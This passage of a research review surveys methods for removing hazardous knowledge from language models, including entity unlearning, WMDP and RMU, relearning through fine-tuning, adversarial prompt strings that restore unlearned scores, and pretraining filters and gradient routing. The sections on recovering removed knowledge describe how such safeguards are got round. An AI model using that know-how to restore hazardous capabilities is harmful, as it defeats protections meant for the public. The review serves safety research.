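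Removing the listed facts about a person did not stop the model from naming that person, either. When Yamashita and colleagues trained Mistral against the triplets alone, it completed only 24 per cent of the target's facts but still named the target from a description 80 per cent of the time. Training against the passages alone removed both abilities, but the model could then name only 17 per cent of other people.

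### One edit for a whole person

Consistency-aware editing (CAE) adapts MEMIT, the method for editing many facts at once. It turns Wikidata facts about the entity into prompts, adds paraphrases, and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than 100. For each prompt *j*, it searches for a change *δ*ⱼ to the activation *h*ⱼ that makes the model reply that it doesn't know. Separate searches can produce changes that conflict, so some facts survive. CAE therefore adds the penalty

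0.05 × ‖(*h*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼ) − (average of the altered activations for earlier prompts)‖²,

which pulls the changes towards a common direction before the method combines them into one update of the weights.

The main test used RWKU, a benchmark with 100 entities to forget. On Llama 3 8B, CAE lowered the score on questions about the target from 79.6 to 15.9, while ordinary MEMIT lowered it to 26.6. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but CAE also lowered the score on closely related facts from 90.7 to 72.2. The three rival editors left that score higher, between 76.4 and 84.1. CAE ranks first because its average of forgetting and retention is 78.1, against 75.4 for the next best method.

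*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* also reports a smaller experiment that removed five people one after another, and presents it as evidence that earlier removals last. The experiment also shows that removing one person can damage what the model knows about others. Removing Bruce Lee lowered the score for Jackie Chan, another martial artist, from 0.79 to 0.57. Removing Jackie Chan then lowered the score for the next person on the list, identified only as "Warren", from 0.76 to 0.26, before Warren's own removal. The fifth person's score barely moved. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, which would matter to anyone removing a long list of names.

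CAE was also weaker on questions that avoided the obvious wording. With CAE, Llama 3.1 8B scored 9.8 on simple questions, 23.4 on questions that used synonyms, and 25.9 on reversed questions. The paper attributes some of the harder cases to the absence of the entity's name.

### Can a model tell which names it knows?

Another way to check for an entity is to look inside the model for a sign that it recognises the name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) searched for such a sign with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts.

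The activations at one point in a layer are a list of numbers, *x*, and a single number usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that converts *x* into a much longer list, *a*(*x*), in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *x* from it:

*x* ≈ *a*(*x*)*W* + *b*.

Its training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for each non-zero entry, so it has to describe each activation with only a few non-zero entries. Researchers often call these entries features. Each feature has its own row in *W*, which is a direction in activation space. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at which texts make it non-zero.

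Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they scored every feature by

(share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it).

The features with the highest and lowest scores worked across all four entity types, and the best ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same pair also distinguished "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine".

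To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers added the direction of one feature to the activations at the end of the name. Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-weight chat model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent details about a player who does not exist. The "unknown" direction seems to work by reducing later layers' attention to the name, so they retrieve less about the entity. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model.

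This complicates tests for removal. Ferrando and colleagues made a model behave as if it had never heard of a player without changing any of its weights, so everything it had learned about the player was still there. CAE trains a model towards replying "I don't know", and could in principle work partly by making a name look unfamiliar.

A model can also recognise a name but get the facts wrong. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, on famous, obscure and invented names. In all four, a classifier could separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, using activations from before the answer began. Yet the models gave fully correct answers in all five attempts for only about 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. More lenient marking raised these counts to 6, 16,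 24 and 33. The small models often identified the person correctly but added false achievements, such as a world title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

The recognition signal also had little effect on what these models did. In 2,520 answers about athletes, most of whom were obscure or invented, they refused twice and hedged once. So a signal that survives an attempt to erase an entity is a useful warning that the erasure is probably incomplete, but the facts may remain even if the signal disappears. The signal also depends on the name appearing in the prompt, so it can't show which facts a model can recall when the entity is described but not named.

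### What a list of names would catch

Names are attractive mainly for practical reasons. Governments already publish lists of controlled pathogens and chemicals, and a tester can turn each name into questions and add its aliases without writing down any dangerous method.

But erasing everything about a named entity removes too much. The facts about a pathogen include the symptoms it causes, its treatment and the history of its outbreaks, and a model that lost them all would be much less useful to doctors and historians. Filtering training text by keyword has the same problem. A limit on the share of questions a model answers correctly would also be misleading, because a good medical reference might exceed it without containing anything that helps an attacker.

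Erasing everything about one entity can also leave dangerous knowledge behind. Suppose a regulator, worried that people might copy dangerous film stunts, put Jackie Chan on the list of entities to erase. The facts about him would include his films and co-stars, but not how to fall from a height or where to place the camera, because that knowledge applies to any performer. A model could learn it from material about other people and keep it after forgetting every fact about him. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that their definition, which covers only one-step triplets, may not capture procedures, and they leave those to future work.

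The methods may also work best on text full of names, which matters less here than instructions for a stunt or a laboratory technique. Such instructions consist mostly of ordinary words. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that the books' many invented names had helped them, and doubted that their technique would carry over to textbooks, which have fewer unusual terms and more general ideas. A small experiment by Yamashita and colleagues also suggests that names are easier to erase. One step of training against Wikipedia text raised prediction error more than twice as much on proper nouns as on common nouns, in both Mistral and Llama.

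## WMDP: a hazardous field defined by exam questions

A regulator worried about knowledge that no list of names would catch, such as how a laboratory technique works, could take a whole field as the unit. Nobody can write out a field in full or say exactly where it ends, so teachers test students on a sample of questions and take the score as a measure of the whole subject. The WMDP benchmark tests language models the same way on hazardous parts of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and many researchers use it to check whether unlearning has worked.

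### Writing the exam

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. Li and colleagues announced a first version with 4,157 questions and later cut it to 3,668, each with four options. The final set has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. For each field, the writers set out the stages of an attack and asked what an attacker would need to know along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

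Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would be unsafe, so Li and colleagues divided knowledge into three levels and wrote WMDP's questions about the middle one. A model should keep the lowest level, general science, and lose the highest, which includes instructions for a weapon. The questions cover precursors, which someone would learn on the way to the dangerous knowledge; neighbours, which are close to it but less sensitive; and components, which are parts of it. If the dangerous knowledge were how to make a soufflé, separating eggs would be a precursor, making meringues a neighbour, and making the thick sauce in the base a component.

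The question writers mostly chose knowledge useful for attacks, because removing knowledge of safety procedures from a model would make it less useful to honest people. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the exam against US export controls.

This screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test of their proxy. Zephyr 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one unlearning method. Both sets were also written through the same process, so they may share stylistic patterns that a model can exploit.

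Li and colleagues think a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts it knows.

### Scrambling a field with RMU

Li and colleagues published the exam with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains the model on ordinary text, not on the exam questions, because they wanted to remove knowledge of the whole field and not just the answers to the sampled questions. The biology forget set consists of research papers, including those the questions were based on. The cybersecurity forget set comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The retain set is text from Wikipedia.

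RMU uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and training adjusts the other to reduce a number called the loss, which has two parts:

*Loss* = *F* + *αR*

*F* = average over forget texts of (1/*n*) Σ ‖*M*′(*t*) − *cu*‖²

*R* = average over retain texts of (1/*n*) Σ ‖*M*′(*t*) − *M*(*t*)‖²

*M*(*t*) is the list of activations that the frozen copy produces at token *t* in one chosen layer, and *M*′(*t*) is the corresponding list from the copy being trained. Each sum runs over the *n* tokens of a text, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists. The vector *u* has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, *c* sets how far along *u* the activations should go, and *α* sets how much the retain part counts.

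Reducing *F* pushes the activations for every hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless vector, which later layers can't use. Reducing *R* keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Li and colleagues changed the weights in only three layers. An earlier version pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice, but they found the direction hardly mattered and the method worked by making the activations very large.

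The table gives percentage scores before and after RMU. "General knowledge" is the overall score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and the last two columns are scores on individual MMLU subjects. Guessing at random would score about 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge | College biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
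| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

These results were impressive in 2024. After the best of three rival methods, Zephyr still scored 43.8 on WMDP biology, and its general knowledge score fell to 51.2.

The virology results are less impressive, because two of the three models fell to about chance on MMLU's virology questions, which are ordinary textbook material that belongs in the retain set. This drop has little effect on the overall MMLU score because virology is only one of 57 subjects. RMU used Wikipedia as its retain set, which provided little information about where hazardous biology ends and ordinary virology begins. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would justify the damage to other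 abilities.

### Passing without reading the question

A model can get many of the biology questions right without knowing much biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reported that the longest option was correct in 42 per cent of them, and that "All of the above" was usually correct when it appeared. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent.

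O'Brien and colleagues then gave three models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50 and 55 per cent, and all three answered the same 405 questions correctly. If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 20. Removing those 405 questions left an 868-question subset called WMDP-Bio Robust.

A second subset, Verified Cloze, prevents the model from comparing options. The tester gives the model only the question and measures the probability it assigns to each answer separately, adjusting for length. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the full list of options, leaving 1,076.

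Scores vary widely between the subsets. One of their models scored 53 per cent on the full exam, 73 per cent on the 405 shortcut questions and 43 per cent on the robust ones. But the shortcut questions probably test some real knowledge too, since someone who knows a field can often pick out the one true statement from four. A similar model, trained on data with the field filtered out, scored only 49 per cent on them.

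That filtered model still scored 40 per cent on the full exam, whereas Zephyr, which is about the same size, scored 31 per cent after RMU. A model that merely lacks knowledge of a subject should still be able to spot a long answer, so Zephyr's lower score suggests that RMU disrupted how it reads biology questions, perhaps instead of removing much of what it knew.

Cybersecurity poses a similar puzzle, because the forget set may not cover most of the exam. *SHRED* (2026), which presents another unlearning method, searched the forget texts for long words from each correct answer. It found at least one for 93 per cent of the biology questions but only 46 per cent of the cybersecurity questions. It then examined five of the cybersecurity matches, and in four the text had nothing to do with the question. One of those questions asked for the output of a short program, which a model has to work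 out rather than simply remember.

From this, *SHRED* estimates that the forget set teaches 10 to 15 per cent of the cybersecurity exam. The estimate rests on only five questions, and one-fifth of 46 per cent is closer to 9. But if the figure is even roughly right, RMU must have lowered the cybersecurity score mainly by disrupting the model's handling of the whole field, rather than by deleting what those texts taught.

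### Counting a field fact by fact

If an exam only samples a field, its users need to know how large the sample is and whether it includes things the model was supposed to keep. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces LUCID, an auditing tool designed to check both. LUCID turns text into a knowledge graph, a network in which each node is an entity and each edge is a fact about the two entities it connects. The edge is the smallest unit LUCID counts.

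LUCID works in three stages:

1. A program extracts facts from the forget set and the retain set and builds a graph of each.
2. LUCID deletes from the forget graph every fact that also appears in the retain graph, since the model is entitled to know it.
3. A language model writes about four questions on each remaining fact, using the passage it came from.

Jiang and colleagues tested LUCID on MUSE rather than WMDP. MUSE is an unlearning benchmark with one forget set of news articles and another of Harry Potter books. About a third of the facts were shared with the retain set, and removing them cut the news graph from 24,763 facts to 16,912 and the books graph from 41,123 to 27,254. MUSE's 100 questions per collection covered only 0.8 per cent of the original news facts and 7.1 per cent of the original book facts. Even these figures are generous, because a question counted as covering a fact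 if it mentioned the same two entities.

The shared facts had made unlearning look worse than it was. After Jiang and colleagues removed them from the news audit, the number of answers counted as failures to forget fell by 71 to 73 per cent under a strict marking rule. Part of this drop came from shortening the audit from 126,224 questions to 69,609. But the failure rate also fell, from about 10.5 to 5.3 per cent for one unlearning method.

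Even so, the remaining failures show that the methods removed little. Under the same strict rule, the model gave 4,688 correct answers about the news articles before unlearning and 3,702 after the most effective method.

LUCID's count is fairly rough. When people checked samples of the extracted facts, they judged 76 per cent of the news facts and 61 per cent of the book facts accurate. The tool also counts a fact as shared only if both graphs record it in exactly the same form. A similar audit of WMDP's biology papers would be useful, since they must overlap a great deal with harmless biology. But a graph of facts would leave out questions that require a model to work something out.

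### Knowledge that comes back

After several kinds of unlearning, much of the lost knowledge returns with further training. In their first experiments, Li and colleagues trained a model further on the cybersecurity forget set after RMU, and its score recovered. They did not aim to prevent this, since a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it offers the model to users. But anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public.

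The extra training behind their result could have revived the old knowledge or taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first group. The models regained 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. If the training contained no hint of the tested facts, the models must still have held them.

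This would mean that the methods had mostly suppressed the knowledge, so that it stayed in the weights but went unused. In one experiment from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model's score on the forgotten material fell from 78.9 to 0, then returned to 78.2 after retraining. Storing the weights at lower precision, a much smaller change than retraining, did not bring the knowledge back. A regulator might accept suppression in a model that people can use only through a company's website, but suppression offers little protection when the weights are public.

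### Can the test teach the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, doubt that these tests are as clear as they seem. They trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors, then tested it on questions about others. The model predated the invented authors, so its earlier training could not have covered them, and details about one author should not have helped it answer questions about another. Its score still rose substantially. It had evidently picked up patterns in how the questions were written, and a retrained model that appears to recover lost facts might be doing the same.

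Prompts can also contain information. Earlier researchers used an automatic search to find a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP biology to nearly 55 per cent. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits, since choosing one of four options takes two bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, which is enough for the answers, though this doesn't show that the string contains them.

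The answer format also affects the score. With a string of this kind in the prompt, a model picked the correct letter 53.9 per cent of the time but produced the correct answer in its own words only 26.3 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests may both overstate and understate how well unlearning works. They recommend that testers limit how much new information a test introduces and try the formats real users would use.

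WMDP's shortcuts make this problem worse. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked at 28 cybersecurity questions after further training. The correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the 21 questions on which accuracy had risen, but in only 14 per cent of the other seven. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that some of the apparent recovery was better guessing.

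However, better guessing probably can't explain the largest recoveries. Feng and colleagues cite a case in which further training raised a model's score on WMDP biology from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, almost back to its original 64.4. Choosing the longest answer scores only 46 per cent, and the best of O'Brien and colleagues' models scored 55 per cent when shown only the answer options. The model Feng and colleagues cite almost certainly still had a good deal of knowledge before the further training.

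A fairer test would use a control, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) does by comparing the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the forget set. If harmless further training brings back the forgotten material in the first model but not in the second, the training has revived the knowledge rather than taught it. Pretraining a second large model is expensive, which is probably why so many researchers skip this check. *BLUR* (2025) found that recovery is stronger when the new training data overlaps more with the unlearned data, but this fits both explanations, since closely related text is also more likely to reveal answers.

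### Is the target too general?

Sondej and Yang argue that unlearned knowledge comes back because unlearning usually damages representations that are too general, meaning patterns of activation that the model also uses for harmless subjects. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The training could remove the fact, but it could also damage the model's representation of what "capital" means, or of what kind of word should follow "is". Later training on almost anything can repair this general damage, which also restores the fact.

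They measured the problem in a small Llama model by comparing the weight changes that different sentences would produce. Unlearning the sentence about Paris affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly. It affected the same fact about Paris only 54 per cent as strongly in German, and only 4 per cent in Portuguese. So the training acted more on English sentences of a certain form than on the fact about France. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* also identifies syntax as a hidden cause of unlearning failures.

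Their remedy, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters each weight change before making it. For a single token, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two lists of numbers. One is the incoming activation, *a*. The other is the gradient, which shows how the layer's output would have to move to make the unwanted answer less likely. CIR removes from both whatever is common across many texts. For activations,

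*a*(specific) = *a*′ − Σ (*a*′ · *p*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ,

where *a*′ is the activation without its component along the average activation. The *p*ᵢ are principal components, the directions in which activations vary most from text to text, and the sum runs over the first 24 of them. For gradients, CIR removes 36. In the example, this should take out most of what the sentences about Paris and Madrid have in common and leave what is particular to France.

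Sondej and Yang also found that durable unlearning does almost no damage elsewhere. In 50 unlearning runs, retraining did not restore the knowledge a model lost before its error on the retain set had risen by 0.1 per cent, but it usually restored what the model lost after that.

In the reported tests on Llama 3.1 8B, CIR reduced accuracy after retraining 80 times as much as the best older method for biology and 30 times as much for cybersecurity, while doing a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. These ratios can make the improvement look larger than it is, because the older methods had almost no lasting effect. If an older method reduced accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, for example, a reduction 80 times as large would be only 8 points.

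The idea has held up in a broader test by the same researchers. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tried an improved version on three models and five forget sets, including two of unwanted behaviour such as flattery. After retraining, the probability of the forgotten answers had fallen 4 to 40 times as much as with the best of five older methods. Of the weight change the researchers measured, older unlearning methods put 33 to 41 per cent into the 50 most general directions, retraining put 34 per cent there, and RepSelect put in about 6 per cent. In the biology forget set, those general directions corresponded to common English words and broad terms such as "virus", while the narrow ones responded to specialist details.

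If this explanation is right, a field is a sensible unit for testing what a model knows but a poor one for removing it. The concepts that connect a hazardous field's facts are the ones it shares with legitimate science. If a developer damages those concepts, the model also loses its knowledge of ordinary virology, and retraining can soon repair the damage. Developers seem able to permanently remove only something much narrower, close to a single fact.

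Sondej and Yang took this approach in their own experiment. They started from a version of WMDP without its skill-based questions, dropped those with long answers, and kept 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions that the model could answer. They then wrote three short sentences for each question, so the field was again represented as a list of facts. They expect that real protection would require orders of magnitude more facts, and note that the existing forget sets consist mostly of harmless text. Experts would have to write a better collection, and publishing it would be dangerous. CIR is also designed to leave general knowledge intact, so it would do little to remove a hazardous skill that draws on the whole field.

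## Keeping a field out: documents, tokens and removable weights

Unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights, where further training can revive it. Developers might do better to prevent the model from learning it. Some researchers drop whole documents from the training data, and others drop individual words. A third approach is to train the model on all the data but confine what it learns about one subject to weights that the developer can later delete. Most of these experiments require pretraining new models, which is expensive, so the models are small. Several teams also removed a harmless subject, such as medicine, instead of a dangerous one.

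### Leaving out documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. One model's data was unfiltered. For the others, the researchers removed documents that seemed to cover hazardous biology, using a filter with two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in, which cleared about 92 per cent of the collection very cheaply.
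2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, scored the remaining documents, and the researchers dropped those above a threshold.

The strongest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage only, where it reduced the share removed to 4.96 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model.

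The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50 per cent on the WMDP biology exam. The filtered models scored at about chance on the version that hides the answer options. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options, probably in part because of the exam's shortcuts. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them on the forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining, such as circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text.

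A gentler and more revealing test is further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The filtered models therefore provide the control that most relearning studies lack, and the result suggests that the knowledge really was absent from them. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information alone explains the filtered models' resistance to training on hazardous material, because rewriting a model's weights in an equivalent form can also change how fast it relearns.

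O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data by having a language model rewrite the forget set with errors. They hoped that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' exam scores. They suspect that the rewritten papers taught the models enough about the style of biology to exploit shortcuts, and that errors inserted one document at a time didn't produce a coherent false belief. Slocum and colleagues' success with false facts about cake baking fits the second explanation, since their documents all supported the same story.

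### Using facts from the prompt

A filtered model may still be able to use a fact that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, while models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract. No defence they tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

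So the filter removed facts without removing the ability to read a technical passage and find an answer in it. Models learn that ability from ordinary text on thousands of subjects, and a filter for hazardous biology leaves nearly all of that text in place.

But this is an easy test of using knowledge. It doesn't show that a filtered model could combine findings from several papers or work out why an experiment failed. A model with no background in a field might handle a single abstract and still be little help with a project.

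The extent to which supplied text weakens a filter depends on who has the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a hazardous paper can also read it, so the model may add little. They also suggest that companies that keep their weights private could benefit by connecting a filtered model to a restricted database for trusted users. Circuit breaking would interfere with this because it stops the model from using the text at all.

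### Leaving out words

Removing whole documents discards useful text when the unwanted material is only a few words long. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, which learned some French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. Their own data includes an article on growing vegetables without soil that briefly mentions foodborne bacteria. Deleting the article would remove useful text about farming, but keeping it would leave in a little medical information.

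They tried to remove medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities but could learn some medicine. They wanted to keep biology, a neighbouring subject.

They first needed a label for every token. They took a sparse autoencoder built for an existing model and found 600 features that responded to medical subjects. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were very active on it, or if one was active and the token was next to another medical one. The second rule let the label cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Running this over the entire training set would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a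 computer virus.

Rathi and Radford used the labels in two ways. With loss masking, the medical words stay in the text, but training ignores the model's errors in predicting them, so the model can still learn something about these words when it uses them to predict what comes next. With removal, a blank marker also replaces each medical word. This hides the words completely but leaves gaps in the sentences.

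They measured the effect on medicine as

slowdown = (computation used to train the filtered model) ÷ (computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well).

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The model trained with medical words removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model with less than one seven-thousandth of the training. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

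The gap between 7,000 and 30 partly reflects where the researchers set each classifier's threshold. For a fairer comparison, they trained models with 521 million weights at many thresholds. When the two methods reduced performance on medicine equally, token filtering consistently harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did.

The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

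Rathi and Radford separately tested how hard it would be to teach the model medicine afterwards, which the 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest model with medical words removed needed 13 times as much medical text as one treated with RMU. With document filtering, the largest model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

### Confining a field to removable weights

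Filtering requires finding the unwanted text, and at the scale of pretraining it will miss some. Gradient routing is meant to cope with this by blocking some of the weight changes that training would normally make, so that text on a chosen subject mainly affects a chosen set of weights.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and tried to isolate biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer they reserved for it one of the 32 attention heads (units that perform attention in parallel) and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. Training then followed three rules.

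| Text | While the model processes it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | All weights are active. | Only the reserved weights |
| A random tenth of the other articles | The reserved weights are off. | Only the remaining weights |
| The rest | All weights are active. | All weights |

The rule for biology articles directs knowledge of biology into the reserved weights, and the rule for the random tenth trains the model to work without those weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

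For a given level of general knowledge, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained on filtered data. This was true even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

Deleting weights could work better than withholding the text, apparently because articles on other subjects contain some biology that nobody labelled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text also tends to change those weights most, an effect researchers call absorption.

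Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model.

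*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each subject to every layer. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject's modules can be on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 configurations. A company could switch on the virology modules for a vetted laboratory and leave them off for everyone else, without training two models.

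Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same research, describes the general weights as frozen while the model trains on text from one of the four categories. In the main experiment, however, on a model with 800 million weights, training also changed the general weights on about half of the batches from these categories. Updating them more often helps the model learn the subject but makes the subject harder to remove.

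Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM performed much like separate models trained on filtered data. With both methods, the performance gap between having a subject and lacking it widened as models grew. Roland and colleagues measured performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error, so lower is better for a removed subject. When they labelled only half of the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85. GRAM's score is less impressive in absolute terms, since the model still predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training.

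The tests also measured only how well models predicted text, not whether they could complete tasks. The attempts to restore a subject used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with more. They don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and says it may never do so.

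### Moving knowledge after pretraining

SGTM and GRAM don't help with a model that already exists. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method for finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. REX copies the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. It then trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, while the router learns to send hazardous tokens to the copies. Finally, it deletes the copies.

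On Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 percentage points, while general knowledge fell by less than 3. Some hazardous knowledge remained in the shared weights, so Jin and colleagues then applied a light round of RMU. A further 250 million tokens of standard training raised the biology score from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. The same training raised the score of a model treated only with RMU from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2.

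This large difference may overstate REX's advantage. In the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe, the developer reattaches the removable experts for this later training, then deletes them again before release. Someone who downloads the public version and trains it further doesn't have these experts to absorb hazardous knowledge.

### When subjects overlap

Roland et al. and Anthropic both see entanglement as a basic obstacle. If a dangerous ability relies on the same knowledge as a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them by any method.

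Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how entanglement affects unlearning. They trained six models on Wikipedia, varying the share of training steps that used SGTM from none to all. The more steps used SGTM, the less biology overlapped with other subjects inside the model. They kept the reserved weights this time and tried to remove biology with three ordinary unlearning methods. With two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, they lost about three-quarters as much.

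This is encouraging because it suggests that entanglement depends partly on training, not only on the subject. But biology was harder to separate from closely related subjects, where separation matters more. It moved only about two-thirds as far from medicine, chemistry and environmental science as it did from history, culture and other distant subjects. Unlearning also did more damage to the closely related subjects.

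### How long does ignorance last?

Estimates of how much training would undo a filter differ enormously. O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance to up to 305 million tokens of training. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model trained without biology articles caught up with an unfiltered one after 85 million tokens of biology. With SGTM, catching up took 92 million tokens, and with RMU it took 13 million. But in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to bring a filtered model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one. Token filtering raised this to 230,000.

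Relative to the original training, the two filtered models needed very different amounts of text to catch up. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had seen roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and the filtered one needed more than half that many. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had seen about a billion tokens of strongly medical text, and the filtered one needed only a ten-thousandth of that.

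The filtered model can't have learned that much medicine from text about the length of a novel. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models on educational web pages and measured how well they predicted medical research papers. Brief training on such papers probably taught the filtered model their style and vocabulary, which was enough to match the score of a model that had never trained on them. Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker the most effective training settings for each model. An exam that hides the answer options is a better test of whether facts have returned, although it covers far fewer of them.

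Even so, their experiment is a warning that filtering can look durable on one measure and fragile on another. Their remedy is to filter the documents and, once every 50 training steps, use some of the removed text to train the model away from predicting it. This raised the retraining needed from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million, about 20 times as much, with little effect on general text. It also made the model worse at biology questions than filtering alone did.

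### Knowledge and disposition

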